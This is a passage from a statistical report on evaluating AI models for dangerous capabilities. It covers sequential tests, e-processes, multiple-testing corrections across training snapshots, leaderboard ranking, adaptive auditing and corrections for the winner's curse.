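Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to shorten the test by choosing more informative questions. They simulated new models on a fixed set of 500 questions and recorded how many questions it took for a 95% confidence sequence to narrow to a target width between 5 and 15 percentage points. For comparison, a single planned interval with a width of 10 points (±5) takes 384 questions for a model scoring near 50%.

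One kind of bet uses an estimate of the average score. The other uses the ratio between the predicted probability of each answer and its probability under the closest version of the null hypothesis. When the simulation supplied the true probability of every answer, tests using the ratio usually finished sooner.

In practice, those probabilities have to be predicted from earlier models' answers, and poor predictions slowed the ratio bets more than the bets on the average. No single way of choosing questions was best for all five kinds of simulated model, whose average accuracy ranged from 16% to 94%, but bets on the average with questions drawn uniformly at random were competitive for all five.

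Targeting questions can backfire because the evidence must never become negative. An answer to a question that was very unlikely to come up has to be weighted heavily, so the gambler has to keep every bet small enough that such an answer can't push the evidence below zero. With uniform sampling, the largest safe upward bet against a true rate of 40% is 0.71 on Hsu and Shekhar's scale. If the least likely question comes up a twentieth as often as it would with uniform sampling, the limit falls to 0.05.

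These findings are preliminary. Each comparison with predicted probabilities uses only 16 runs per kind of model. The software also checks a grid of possible scores, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar say does not in general guarantee 95% coverage. Finally, the method estimates the model's average on those 500 questions, whereas a capability threshold normally concerns a wider class of tasks.

### Budgets and near misses

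For a fixed budget, an O'Brien–Fleming boundary or the matching spending function is usually best, because it adds only about 3% to the maximum number of questions. A confidence sequence would waste much of the budget guarding against looks that will never happen. For monitoring without a planned end, the developer needs a confidence sequence or an e-process. Wald's test suits expensive tasks when the developer can specify two rates to test against each other and tolerate an occasional long run.

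The choice matters most after a near miss. Suppose the developer plans a single test of 250 questions with an alarm at 116, and the model gets 113. The developer might then ask 250 more and apply the usual 1.96 threshold to all 500. Doing this whenever the score is between 111 and 115 raises the false alarm rate from 2.3% to about 3.2%. Further extensions raise it again, and if the developer kept extending until the alarm sounded, the rate would approach 100%.

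Brannath and Fischer explain the problem by translating such tests into e-values. At each look, the conditional error is the chance that the rest of the test will produce a false alarm, given the results so far. Dividing it by the test's overall error rate gives an e-value. When a planned test ends without an alarm, or a group-sequential test passes its last look without one, the conditional error is zero and so is the e-value. Like a bettor who has lost the whole stake, the test then has nothing left to multiply, so no later result can raise the e-value above zero.

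Extending a test is harmless if the developer decides to do it while some conditional error remains, meaning that the unanswered questions could still produce a false alarm. Suppose the model has 94 correct answers after 200 of the 250 questions. It needs 22 more from the last 50 to trigger an alarm, and a model with a true rate of 40% has a 33% chance of getting them. The developer can therefore replace those 50 questions with any test on new questions whose false alarm rate is at most 33%, such as an alarm at 84 correct answers out of 200. The overall false alarm rate stays within its original limit, and the chance that a model with a true rate of 50% triggers an alarm on the remaining questions rises from 84% to 99%.

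Continuing past the lower line in Wald's test also breaks the stated guarantee, but the increase in false alarms is limited. In the example above, the rate would rise from 4.8% to at most 5.9%, the figure given earlier for a lead of seven with unlimited questions.

With an e-process or a confidence sequence, a developer can safely add questions after a near miss. If the evidence is 11 and the alarm is at 20, they can ask more questions and keep multiplying, because the 5% limit on false alarms already covers every later look. But they have to carry the old evidence forward. If they reset it to 1 whenever the model has a bad run, each restart adds a new chance, of up to 5%, of a false alarm, and with enough restarts a false alarm becomes almost certain.

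## Testing a series of models that change during training

The rules for repeated looks assume that every answer comes from the same model. Snapshots violate that assumption because training can change the model's abilities between tests. Each of the developer's twelve snapshots has its own true rate, so there are twelve null hypotheses, and some may be true while others are false.

The developer therefore has to decide what an alarm means. It could mean that at least one snapshot is above 40%, which contradicts the assumption that all twelve are at or below it, or that snapshot 12 in particular is above 40%, whatever the other eleven can do. Knowing that some snapshot is above the threshold may be enough to justify tightening security around the training run, since somebody could steal that snapshot, but a decision to release snapshot 12 requires evidence about that specific snapshot.

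### A stricter line for every snapshot

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among several tests. Robertson, Wason and Bretz (2020), in *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates*, explain that regulators expect confirmatory drug trials to keep this rate below a set limit, whichever of the hypotheses happen to be true. The simplest way to do so is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false rejection can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

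P(at least one false rejection) ≤ 12 × (5%/12) = 5%.

Each snapshot now needs a p-value of 0.42% or less. A score of 29 out of 50 has a p-value of 0.76% and a score of 30 has one of 0.34%, so the alarm line moves from 25 to 30. With twelve independent tests at a true rate of 40%, the chance of a false alarm falls from 71% to 4.0%. The guarantee doesn't require independence, so it also holds if the developer uses the same questions on every snapshot. The developer can also tell which snapshot caused each alarm.

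The correction makes the test much less sensitive. A snapshot with a true rate of 60% gets at least 25 answers right 94% of the time, but at least 30 right only 56% of the time.

The developer can divide the 5% chance of a false alarm unequally among the snapshots, as long as they fix the shares in advance. If the release candidate gets half, it needs 28 correct answers, and the test detects a true rate of 60% with probability 77%. The other eleven snapshots then need 31 correct answers each, which lowers the probability of detecting that rate in each of them to 45%.

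A looser limit on false alarms is sometimes appropriate. Robertson and colleagues report advice from two statisticians, Westfall and Bretz, that tests for serious, known side effects of a drug need no correction, because missing one is much worse than a false alarm. A developer who takes a similar view of dangerous capabilities could allow a family-wise rate of 20%. The line would then be 28 for every snapshot, with an actual false alarm rate of 18% and a 77% chance of catching a true rate of 60%.

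### One bet carried through training

The developer could instead carry a single e-process from each snapshot to the next. If every snapshot has a true rate of at most 40%, the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. Carrying the e-process forward multiplies the snapshots' e-values together, which *E-values* (2019) treats as the standard way to merge results that arrive in sequence.

But a harmless snapshot reduces the evidence. If each correct answer multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and each wrong answer multiplies it by 2/3, a typical snapshot with 20 correct and 30 wrong answers divides it by 1.5^10, or about 58. Each such snapshot lowers the natural logarithm of the evidence by about 4.

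After eleven such snapshots, the model is 110 answers behind. The alarm sounds at a lead of 8, so the last snapshot would have to gain 118 answers, which is impossible on a test of 50 questions. A smaller bet, with factors of 1.25 and 5/6, loses only about 1 unit per snapshot, but it also gains less from each correct answer, and a perfect score on the last snapshot would still not set off the alarm.

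The order of the snapshots therefore matters. If the first snapshot has a true rate of 60%, the carried bet detects it within that snapshot's 50 questions 76% of the time. If the first snapshot is harmless and the second has the 60% rate, the chance drops to a little over a quarter. Multiplying suits a series in which most snapshots are above the threshold, but developers usually worry about an ability that appears late.

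### Twelve bets with separate stakes

To keep some money for later snapshots, the gambler can divide her stake into twelve equal parts before training starts and bet one part on each snapshot. Her wealth is then the average of twelve e-processes, with each untested snapshot counted as 1. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, prove that the running average is valid at any stopping time, just as the running product is. They also show that no valid way of merging a sequence of e-values can beat every strategy in which the gambler, as here, decides before each result how much money to risk.

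The alarm still sounds when her total wealth reaches 20. If one snapshot supplies all the evidence, its own bet must reach about 12 × 20 = 240. A lead of 13 brings the bet to only 195, so the snapshot needs a lead of 14, which brings it to 292. The developer can stop the test whenever the snapshot reaches that lead. The Bonferroni correction gives the same threshold of 240, because each bet reaches 240 with probability at most 1/240, so the chance that any of the twelve does is at most 5%.

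The table compares the rules when one snapshot has a true rate of 60% and the others have 40%. The last two columns give the chance that the alarm sounds during the 60% snapshot's test.

| Rule | False alarm, twelve snapshots at 40% | Catches a first snapshot at 60% | Catches a last snapshot at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 correct, no correction | 71% | 94% | 94% |
| 30 of 50 correct (Bonferroni) | 4.0% | 56% | 56% |
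| One carried bet, overall lead of 8 | 3.9% | 76% | almost 0% |
| Twelve averaged bets, lead of 14 in one snapshot | about 1.6% | 39% | 39% |

Averaging solves the problem of late rises but catches fewer dangerous snapshots than Bonferroni. As with a single bet, committing to 50 questions per snapshot allows a lower threshold, here a lead of 12. With that threshold, the developer can still stop early, the false alarm rate is 4.6%, and the chance of detection is 51%, close to Bonferroni's 56%.

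Longer tests help even more. At a true rate of 60%, reaching a lead of 14 takes 70 questions on average, so many 50-question tests end before reaching it. With 100 questions per snapshot, the averaged bets detect a true rate of 60% in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for Bonferroni.

The gambler can also let each bet continue into later snapshots, which is useful when an ability persists once it has appeared. If the last two snapshots both have a true rate of 60%, the bet that started with the first of them covers 100 questions and reaches a lead of 14 at least 82% of the time. Averaged bets that stop at the end of each snapshot detect at least one of the two 63% of the time, and Bonferroni does so 81% of the time.

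But an alarm from a continued bet doesn't show which snapshot is above the threshold. Separate bets can also leave this unclear. If two snapshots finish with leads of 12, each has evidence of 130, and the average across all twelve bets is above 20 even if the other ten have lost everything. The developer can conclude that some snapshot is above 40%, but can't identify which one, because neither of the two has reached the required 240.

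### Testing in a fixed order

If the model's ability only grows during training, the last snapshot is the most capable, and the developer can avoid the correction by testing it first. In fixed-order testing, also called the fixed sequence procedure, the developer lists the hypotheses in advance and tests each at the full 5% level, but must stop at the first one the test fails to reject. *Controlling Familywise Error When Rejecting at Most One Null Hypothesis* (2017) credits the procedure to work from the 1990s by Maurer and colleagues and by Hsu and Berger.

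Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for multiple tests because it stops at the first null hypothesis it fails to reject. A false rejection can therefore happen only if it rejects the first true null hypothesis on the list. That test has at most a 5% chance of error, so the chance of any false rejection is also at most 5%, however many hypotheses follow.

For the twelve snapshots, the developer starts with the last and works backwards. A snapshot passes the test if it scores at least 27 of 50, which gives a false alarm rate of 3.1%. If the last snapshot has a true rate of 60%, the test detects it 84% of the time, compared with 56% under a Bonferroni correction. If the last snapshot passes, the developer tests the eleventh in the same way, then the tenth, and stops at the first that doesn't pass. The stopping point gives an estimate of when the ability appeared. Working forwards would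 be useless because the first harmless snapshot would usually end the procedure.

If ability falls during training, the error guarantee still holds, but the procedure loses its power to detect a snapshot above the threshold. Suppose only the seventh snapshot is above it. The developer would have to falsely reject the null hypothesis for all five later snapshots before testing the seventh, which almost never happens. Ability can fall because safety training teaches a model to refuse, or because training on one kind of task makes it worse at another. Anthropic's Claude 4 snapshots, for example, differed in which dangerous tasks they did best.

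A developer who expects safety training to hide some abilities can make two lists, one for snapshots with safety training and one for those without, and allow each list a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The threshold is then 28 of 50. If the first snapshot in either list has a true rate of 60%, it will reach that threshold 77% of the time. Fixed-order testing still can't give a warning during training, because the developer has to wait for the last snapshot before starting.

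### Watching for a change

Engineers who monitor a process for a sudden change have a different approach. They stop old results from weighing down new ones by restarting the evidence, and in return they accept that a false alarm will eventually happen. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalise two classical methods, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. With a betting factor for each new answer, the rules are

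CUSUM: new value = factor × max(old value, 1);

Shiryaev–Roberts: new value = factor × (old value + 1).

CUSUM restarts from 1 whenever the evidence falls below 1, so eleven harmless snapshots no longer delay the alarm. With factors of 1.5 and 2/3 and an alarm threshold of 20, the alarm sounds when the lead has risen by 8 from its lowest point. If the twelfth snapshot has a true rate of 60%, the alarm takes at most about 30 questions on average, and it sounds within the snapshot's 50 questions at least 76% of the time.

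The Shiryaev–Roberts rule describes a gambler who brings one new unit of money to every question and bets everything she has. While the null hypothesis holds, her average wealth when she stops can't exceed the average amount she has brought. If she stops when she has at least c, she must have brought at least c on average, and since she brings one unit per question,

average number of questions before a false alarm ≥ c.

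The CUSUM value never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts value, so the same guarantee covers it. Shin and colleagues call any process with this guarantee an e-detector. They recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when both use the same alarm level, because it always detects a change at least as early as CUSUM.

The guarantee for CUSUM can be very conservative. In the example above, the guaranteed average is at least 20 questions before a false alarm, but the actual average at a true rate of 40% is 329. Even so, a developer who tests twelve harmless snapshots, with 600 questions in all, would get at least one false alarm more than 80% of the time.

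A long average wait before a false alarm does not ensure a small chance of ever having one. If false alarms come at random about once every 600 questions, a training run that uses 600 questions has a 63% chance of at least one. A long average wait is a reasonable aim if an alarm only triggers a second test on new questions. If an alarm halts training or delays a release, the developer probably wants a small chance of ever having a false one.

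Shin and colleagues show how to get that with the same method. The gambler divides her original stake among the possible starting points, in shares that add up to at most 1, instead of bringing new money each time. With an alarm threshold of 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is then at most 5%. The averaged bets do this with twelve equal shares. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) likewise notes that methods that limit the chance of a false alarm often take longer to detect a change.

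The delay grows slowly. If the developer doesn't know how many snapshots there will be, it can give snapshot j a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), so that the shares never add up to more than 1, however long training continues. The first snapshot then needs a lead of 10, the twelfth 20, and the hundredth 31.

Shin and colleagues tried an e-detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They set it to detect a change from losing by an average of at least one point to winning by an average of more than one, with false alarms at least 1,000 games apart on average, which is more than ten regular seasons. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team. The method required only the assumption that no team would win by more than 80 points, not a model of how scores vary.

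### Snapshots, settings and tests

Using several elicitation settings and tests also increases the number of looks. If the developer tests each of the twelve snapshots with two elicitation settings on five tests, there are 12 × 2 × 5 = 120 results. Checking each result repeatedly as the answers arrive would add more looks. With 50 questions per result, the Bonferroni threshold is now 33 correct answers, and a model with a true rate of 60% has only a 24% chance of reaching it on any one result.

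The developer can make up for this with longer tests, and the number of questions needed per test grows much more slowly than the number of results. To detect a true rate of 60% about 80% of the time, a single result needs about 40 questions. With twelve results, each needs about 75, and with 120, each needs about 105. The total still rises steeply, from 40 questions to roughly 12,600, so dropping settings that are unlikely to reveal anything may save more questions than any refinement of the statistics.

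The developer also has to decide which results belong to one family. If biology and cyber results lead to separate decisions, allowing each a 5% chance of a false alarm is defensible, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the two can then be almost 10%.

### Leaderboards with many models and many looks

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* deals with a similar problem. Its method, BB-EDGE, compares every pair of models on a fixed benchmark, repeats the whole benchmark many times, and limits the probability of ever claiming that one model is better than another when it isn't. With ten models, there are 90 possible claims, because either model in each of the 45 pairs could be better.

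The simulations used ten artificial models, 100 questions and up to 100 repetitions of the benchmark. They varied whether answers within a group of questions depended on each other, and whether one model could be better than another on some questions and worse on others. The table shows the share of 500 simulated leaderboards with at least one false claim at any look at the results, against a target of 5%.

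| Method | What it allows for | Leaderboards with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing average scores | Neither many pairs nor many looks | 100% |
| t-tests with Holm's correction | Many pairs, but one look | 21% to 30% |
| SERPANT | Many pairs and looks, if questions are independent and alike | 0.6% to 90% |
| BB-EDGE | Many pairs and looks, with dependent or varied questions | 0% |

The t-tests show the effect of correcting for the number of models but not the number of looks. SERPANT's error rate was 0.6% when its assumptions held and between 39% and 90% when they didn't. BB-EDGE avoids this increase by grouping questions whose answers may depend on one another and betting on each group in proportion to its size. Its error rate of zero suggests that it is stricter than a 5% target requires.

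To decide which claims to accept, BB-EDGE uses a rule called direct e-Holm, which could equally decide which snapshots are above a capability threshold. For a 5% family-wise rate, a result needs evidence of at least

20 + Σ (20 − E), summed over all results whose evidence E is below 20.

The rule makes it easier to name individual snapshots when several show strong evidence. If eleven of twelve snapshots have evidence near zero, the twelfth still needs 240 to be named. If five are above 20 and the other seven are near zero, each of the five needs only 160.

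On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, BB-EDGE ranked 41 of the 45 pairs among ten real models after two runs. The fastest comparable method with the same guarantee needed six runs. The ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over all twenty runs in nine cases, always because of three closely matched models.

Leaderboard developers can also add models later if they reserve part of the 5% for them from the start. When BB-EDGE reuses stored answers from the earlier models, the decision to add a model must not depend on those answers, as when another company releases a new model. All the claims concern average scores on the chosen benchmark, so a model that ranks first may still be well below a capability threshold, and the ranking may not hold on other tasks.

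### Auditors who choose the next question

Testers often look for a weakness by following up whatever seems promising, so it is hard to count their tests in advance. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) treat this search as a series of bets. At each step, an auditor picks a subgroup of cases on which she expects the system to do badly, draws a case from it and bets on the result. The null hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum accuracy on every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. If that is true, none of her bets is favourable, so she can change subgroups as often as she likes without correcting for each one.

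The bettor may need many attempts to find a weak subgroup, and her early losses would reduce a single bet carried from case to case. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested bets that restart at every case, with shares of the stake that add up to 1, as Shin and colleagues suggest.

The first experiment simulated right and wrong answers to 448 science questions from GPQA. The required accuracy was 85%, and in the most severe version the system got only 25% to 40% of chemistry questions right. An automated auditor used the answers so far to choose each next question, up to a limit of 250. Of the betting methods compared for this auditor, restarted bets that also learned the likely failure rate detected the weakness most often. Restarting made little difference when the auditor had to fix the assumed failure rate in advance. An auditor who knew the weak subgroup from the start could finish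 in as few as 15 to 25 questions.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across individual categories. With the required accuracy set at 83%, the auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. An auditor using the same restarted bets again needed the fewest cases, apart from one who knew in advance where the system did badly.

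Zhou and colleagues also test the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a set budget of cases. If the test rejects this claim, the system passes the audit. Although a system can fail early, they prove that any test that stays valid at every look has a probability no higher than its error rate of passing a sound system before the budget runs out.

Even a pass provides little information if the auditor is weak. In the first experiment, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a serious weakness in chemistry. The statistics were correct, since those systems had passed those particular audits, but a reader could mistake a pass for proof that the system had no weakness. That conclusion requires a strategy that is certain to find any existing failure eventually, and even then it holds only as the budget grows without limit.

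To test for dangerous capabilities, the developer would reverse the direction of the bets and look for a task type or elicitation setting in which the model does too well. A weak auditor would again be a problem, because a model that has the capability could go undetected through a long series of poor prompts. Zhou and colleagues used only automated auditors and left open for future work how well the method suits teams of people and AI agents searching together.

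## Correcting the score of the result that was picked

An alarm rule with the right error rate can still lead a developer to publish a score that is too high. Under the Bonferroni rule for twelve snapshots, the alarm sounds at 30 correct answers out of 50. A snapshot with a true rate of 50% must score at least 60% to set it off, and when it does, its score averages 62%. The alarm is correct, because the snapshot's true rate is above the 40% threshold, but the score overstates the snapshot's ability by about twelve points on average.

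This is the winner's curse: the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true value of what was picked. It also affects scores that set off no alarm. Suppose the twelve snapshots get 26, 25, 24, 23, 22, 21, 20, 18, 17, 16, 15 and 13 answers right out of 50, an average of 20, or 40%. The best score, 52%, is about what the best of twelve would average if every snapshot's true rate were 40%. The usual 95% interval for that score runs from 38% to 66%. When twelve snapshots are equally able, such an interval for the best one misses the true rate 26% of the time instead of 5%, almost always because it is too high.

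### A second test on new questions

The simplest correction is to test the chosen snapshot again on questions that played no part in the choice, and report only the new score. Luck on the new questions is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so an ordinary interval is valid again. This method doesn't require knowing how many snapshots there were or how the developer chose between them. If the snapshot gets 84 of 200 new questions right, its score is 42%, with an interval from 35% to 49%.

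Adding the old answers to the new ones would bring back part of the bias. The combined score would be 110 out of 250, or 44%. The old questions make up a fifth of the total, so a fifth of the old overshoot would remain. That remaining fifth is 2.3 points on average if every snapshot has a true rate of 40%.

The developer also has to publish the second score, whatever it is. Retesting the best three snapshots on 200 questions each and reporting the highest result would overshoot by another 2.9 points on average if the three are equally able. The new questions must be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to ensure when experts have to write them from scratch. The retest also measures only the snapshot the developer picked, which may not be the best of the twelve.

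### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

A developer who can't get new questions can hold back some of the existing ones. The developer scores all twelve snapshots on the first 25 questions, picks the best, and reports its score on the other 25. Suppose the snapshot with 26 correct answers overall got 15 of the first 25, more than any other snapshot, and 11 of the rest. Its reported score is then 44%, with an interval from 25% to 63%.

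Splitting widens the interval and also makes the choice worse. In the earlier example of twelve elicitation settings whose true rates varied by 6.9 points, the setting chosen on 50 questions had an average true rate of 48%. Choosing on 25 questions lowered that to 46.5%.

A single split also depends on which questions happen to fall in which half, so *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* averages over several. Its method, SIREN, starts after someone has finished tuning prompts or programs. The developer freezes the list of candidates and sets aside questions that the tuning never used. SIREN then divides those questions at random into two halves, ten times over. In each split, the first half gives every candidate a score s and a weight proportional to

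exp(s/τ),

where a smaller τ favours high scores more strongly. The second half gives the weighted average of the candidates' scores, and SIREN reports the mean of the ten averages. To get an interval, it works out how much each question contributed, both directly and through its influence on the weights, and varies those contributions at random 2,000 times. It doesn't have to rerun the tuning.

When two candidates nearly tie, a few questions can change which one wins, so an interval based on a single winner is unreliable. SIREN uses weights to avoid this problem. In simulations with two candidates, 95% intervals built on picking one winner per split covered their target as little as 89.8% of the time. With weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

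The weights also change what the reported number means. The main experiments used τ = 1, and scores lie between 0 and 1, so a snapshot at 52% gets only exp(0.12), or 1.13, times the weight of one at 40%. For the twelve scores above, the best snapshot would have a weight of 9.4%, compared with 8.3% under equal weighting, and SIREN would report roughly the average of all twelve. That is the score to expect if a developer deploys a candidate almost at random, whereas a capability threshold concerns the best candidate. With τ = 0.1, the value used in the simulations, the best snapshot's weight would be 21%.

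### Intervals that cover all twelve

The developer can also leave the score at 52% and widen the interval. With a Bonferroni correction, all twelve intervals simultaneously contain their true rates at least 95% of the time. The winner's interval is one of the twelve, so it is valid however the developer picked the winner. It extends 2.87 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, which gives a range of 32% to 72%.

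This method uses every question and assumes nothing about how the scores depend on one another. If the snapshots answered the same questions and the developer knows that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, an interval of ±2.55 standard errors is enough, which narrows it from ±20 points to ±18. The same interval covers the highest true rate among the twelve snapshots, which is the rate a threshold concerns. The method's weakness is that the interval is just as wide when the winner is far ahead as when it is barely ahead.

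*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) addresses that with a "zoom correction". Candidates that are far behind had almost no chance of winning, so the method allocates less of the 5% error rate to them. The winner's interval shrinks towards the ordinary one as its lead grows.

This makes no difference on a short test. By their formula, a rival stops affecting the lower limit only when it trails the winner by more than four times the interval's margin of error. Even the ordinary margin is 14 points here, so a rival would have to trail by more than 56 points, which is impossible when the winner scored 52%. On a test of 500 questions, the required gap would be about 18 to 25 points, and a weak early snapshot might well trail by that much.

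### Allowing for the fact that it won

Another approach is to measure how surprising the winner's score is among scores high enough to win. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) shows that, for independent scores, the winner's p-value divided by the smallest of the others is itself a valid p-value, given that the candidate won. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) states the resulting rule, which is to reject the null hypothesis if the smallest p-value is below α times the next smallest, where α is the allowed error rate.

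A score of 26 has a p-value of 5.7%, and the runner-up's score of 25 has a p-value of 9.8%. Their ratio is 0.59, which is no evidence that the best snapshot is above 40%. (This is approximate because the scores are whole numbers.) With the runner-up at 25, the winner would need 30 correct answers to pass at the 5% level, as many as under Bonferroni. If the other snapshots had true rates near 20%, the runner-up would typically get about 15, and the winner would need only 27. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* makes the general point that the conditional method can beat simultaneous intervals only if some of the other candidates are well below the threshold.

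The conditional interval works badly when the top two scores are nearly tied. With scores of 26 and 25, it runs from below zero to 63%, and its middle estimate of 36% is lower than the average of all twelve snapshots. If a snapshot with a very low true rate won, it would probably win narrowly, so a narrow win can't rule out a very low rate. If the runner-up had scored 20 instead of 25, the interval would run from 34% to 66%. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that intervals of this kind have infinite average length.

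*Inference on Winners*, by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, proposes a hybrid method. It first builds simultaneous intervals for all the candidates, then computes a final interval for the winner, conditional on that candidate having won and on its first interval containing its true value. The final interval can't extend beyond the first one. If the developer assigns a tenth of the 5% error rate to the first step, the lower limit in the example can't fall below 27%. The method assumes normally distributed errors whose correlations are known or can be estimated.

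### Shrinking towards the average

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the same bias the optimizer's curse. When someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, its true value tends to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased. They recommend combining each estimate with what was known about the options beforehand, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

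The developer can use the twelve scores themselves to decide how far to pull. The counts of correct answers have a variance of 17.6. Luck alone would produce 50 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12, so the real share of the variance is about (17.6 − 12)/17.6, or 32%. The best snapshot is 12 points above the average of 40%, and keeping 32% of that lead gives

40% + 0.32 × 12 points ≈ 44%.

If the true rates follow a bell curve with this average and spread, the corrected score needs no further adjustment for selection, because it is the best estimate for that snapshot whether the snapshot ranked first or last.

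However, twelve scores are too few to measure the spread well. If all twelve snapshots had a true rate of 40%, luck would still produce a variance this large about one time in seven, and the correct adjusted score would then be 40%. Testing every snapshot on the same 50 questions causes a different error. If those questions happen to be easy, all the scores are too high, and so is the average the method pulls them towards.

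For dangerous capabilities, shrinkage is most worrying when one snapshot really does differ from the rest. If eleven snapshots have a true rate of 20% and one has a true rate of 60%, a score of 60% for that one shrinks to about 52%. A developer who knows that a snapshot comes from a new stage of training shouldn't shrink its score towards those of earlier snapshots.

Here are the results for the snapshot with 26 correct answers out of 50:

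| Correction | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% to 66% |
| Retest, 84 of 200 new questions correct | 42% | 35% to 49% |
| Split, 11 of the held-back 25 correct | 44% | 25% to 63% |
| Intervals for all twelve | 52% | 32% to 72% |
| Conditional on winning, runner-up at 25 | 36% | below 0% to 63% |
| Shrinkage | 44% | 36% to 52% |

The retest is the most precise correction that doesn't rely on a model of how the snapshots vary, but it requires 200 more questions. The shrinkage interval looks nearly as precise only because it treats the average and the spread as known.

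### How large the bias is in practice

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* measured the gap on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. It used eleven open-weight models, two tuning methods and four tuning budgets, which makes 176 combinations. The highest score was above SIREN's reference value by the following averages:

| Subject and tuning method | Highest score | SIREN |
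|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 points | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 points | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | −0.20 |

The differences in the first column come mostly from the choice of reference value rather than from the winner's curse. The reference value is the score of SIREN's weighted mixture, which includes the weaker candidates, so even a perfectly measured winner would score above it. When the paper compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Luck therefore added very little in these experiments, and the choice between the two numbers depends mainly on whether one wants to report the winner's score or the mixture's.

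In the paper's simulations, every candidate was equally good, so any difference in their scores came from luck. When one system tried 50 configurations and another tried three, the system with more tries had the higher best score 94% of the time. With ten tries against three, it did so 76% of the time.

In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) found a larger effect in a setting much like a developer choosing among snapshots. They studied programs that learn to spot unusual graphs, such as the structures of toxic molecules. A widely used benchmark saves each program at many points in training and keeps the version that does best on the test data. They compared that version with the last one from the same training run, for twelve programs on nine datasets. The score is the chance, in percent, that a program ranks a random unusual graph above a random normal one. Keeping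 the best version instead of the last raised the score by 5.12 points on average, with a 95% interval from 3.97 to 6.24.

To find out how much of the gain was luck, they chose the version on one half of the test graphs and scored it on the other half. About half of the gain was linked to choosing and scoring on the same graphs. The rest remained on graphs not used for the choice, so some versions really were better than the last one. Replacing the best version's score with the last version's would therefore overcorrect. The two leading programs stayed in front under every rule for choosing a version, but the order of the others changed.

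Some researchers check instead whether their result depends on one lucky setting. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) trains a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviors it picked up in fine-tuning, and reports that nearby values of two important settings work about equally well. This makes it less likely that the method works only at one particular value, but it doesn't measure the winner's curse. If many settings are equally good, any lead the best one has is luck, and only examples that played no part in the choice can show how large that lead was.

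### When the number of tries is hidden

Most of these corrections require the number of candidates or all of their scores, and outsiders may have neither. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe such a case on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote between two anonymous models' answers. They found that the site let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants leading up to the Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

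To see how far apart chance alone could put two ratings, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and a difference of 17 is not unusual. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

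How much a company gains from many variants is disputed. The paper's simulated figures are inconsistent, at about 100 points for ten variants in the summary and about 50 points for twenty in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrarily chosen variance unrelated to real ratings. *Feedback on Figure 7*, which disputes the same simulation, reports that identical submissions differed negligibly even after 50 variants.

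An outsider can settle part of this dispute with the upper limit given earlier. For K candidates, the average overshoot is at most √(2 ln K) standard errors, whichever one the company picks. A margin of 21 points means a standard error of about 11, so with 27 variants luck can add at most 28 points on average. It adds less for a model with more votes, because its standard error is smaller. Any gain beyond the limit must come from real differences between the variants, and the company keeps that gain if it releases the variant it tested. Singh and colleagues point out that the site didn't guarantee that the company would release that variant. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, the leaderboard will include only generally available models, but that doesn't by itself show how many variants a company tried first.

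The limit is useful even when K, the number of tries, is a guess. On a 50-question test with a true rate of 40%, increasing K from 12 to 1,000 raises the limit only from 15 points to 26.

An outsider can also turn the question around and work out how many tries a result would survive. By the Bonferroni correction, a score with p-value p is still significant at the 5% level after up to 0.05/p tries. Against a true rate of 40%, these are the limits:

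| Correct answers out of 50 | p-value | Tries it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5.7% | none |
| 30 | 0.34% | 14 |
| 33 | 0.018% | about 280 |
| 35 | 0.0017% | about 2,900 |

A published score of 35 is therefore strong evidence that some candidate was above 40%, unless the developer made thousands of attempts. A score of 30 is convincing only if the reader believes the developer made no more than 14 attempts.

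Both calculations assume that the candidates existed before anyone saw their scores. An automatic tuner may use each prompt's score to write the next one, and if it keeps testing on the same questions, it can gradually fit its prompts to them. K then has to count every prompt the tuner might have produced, which could be far more than the number it tried.

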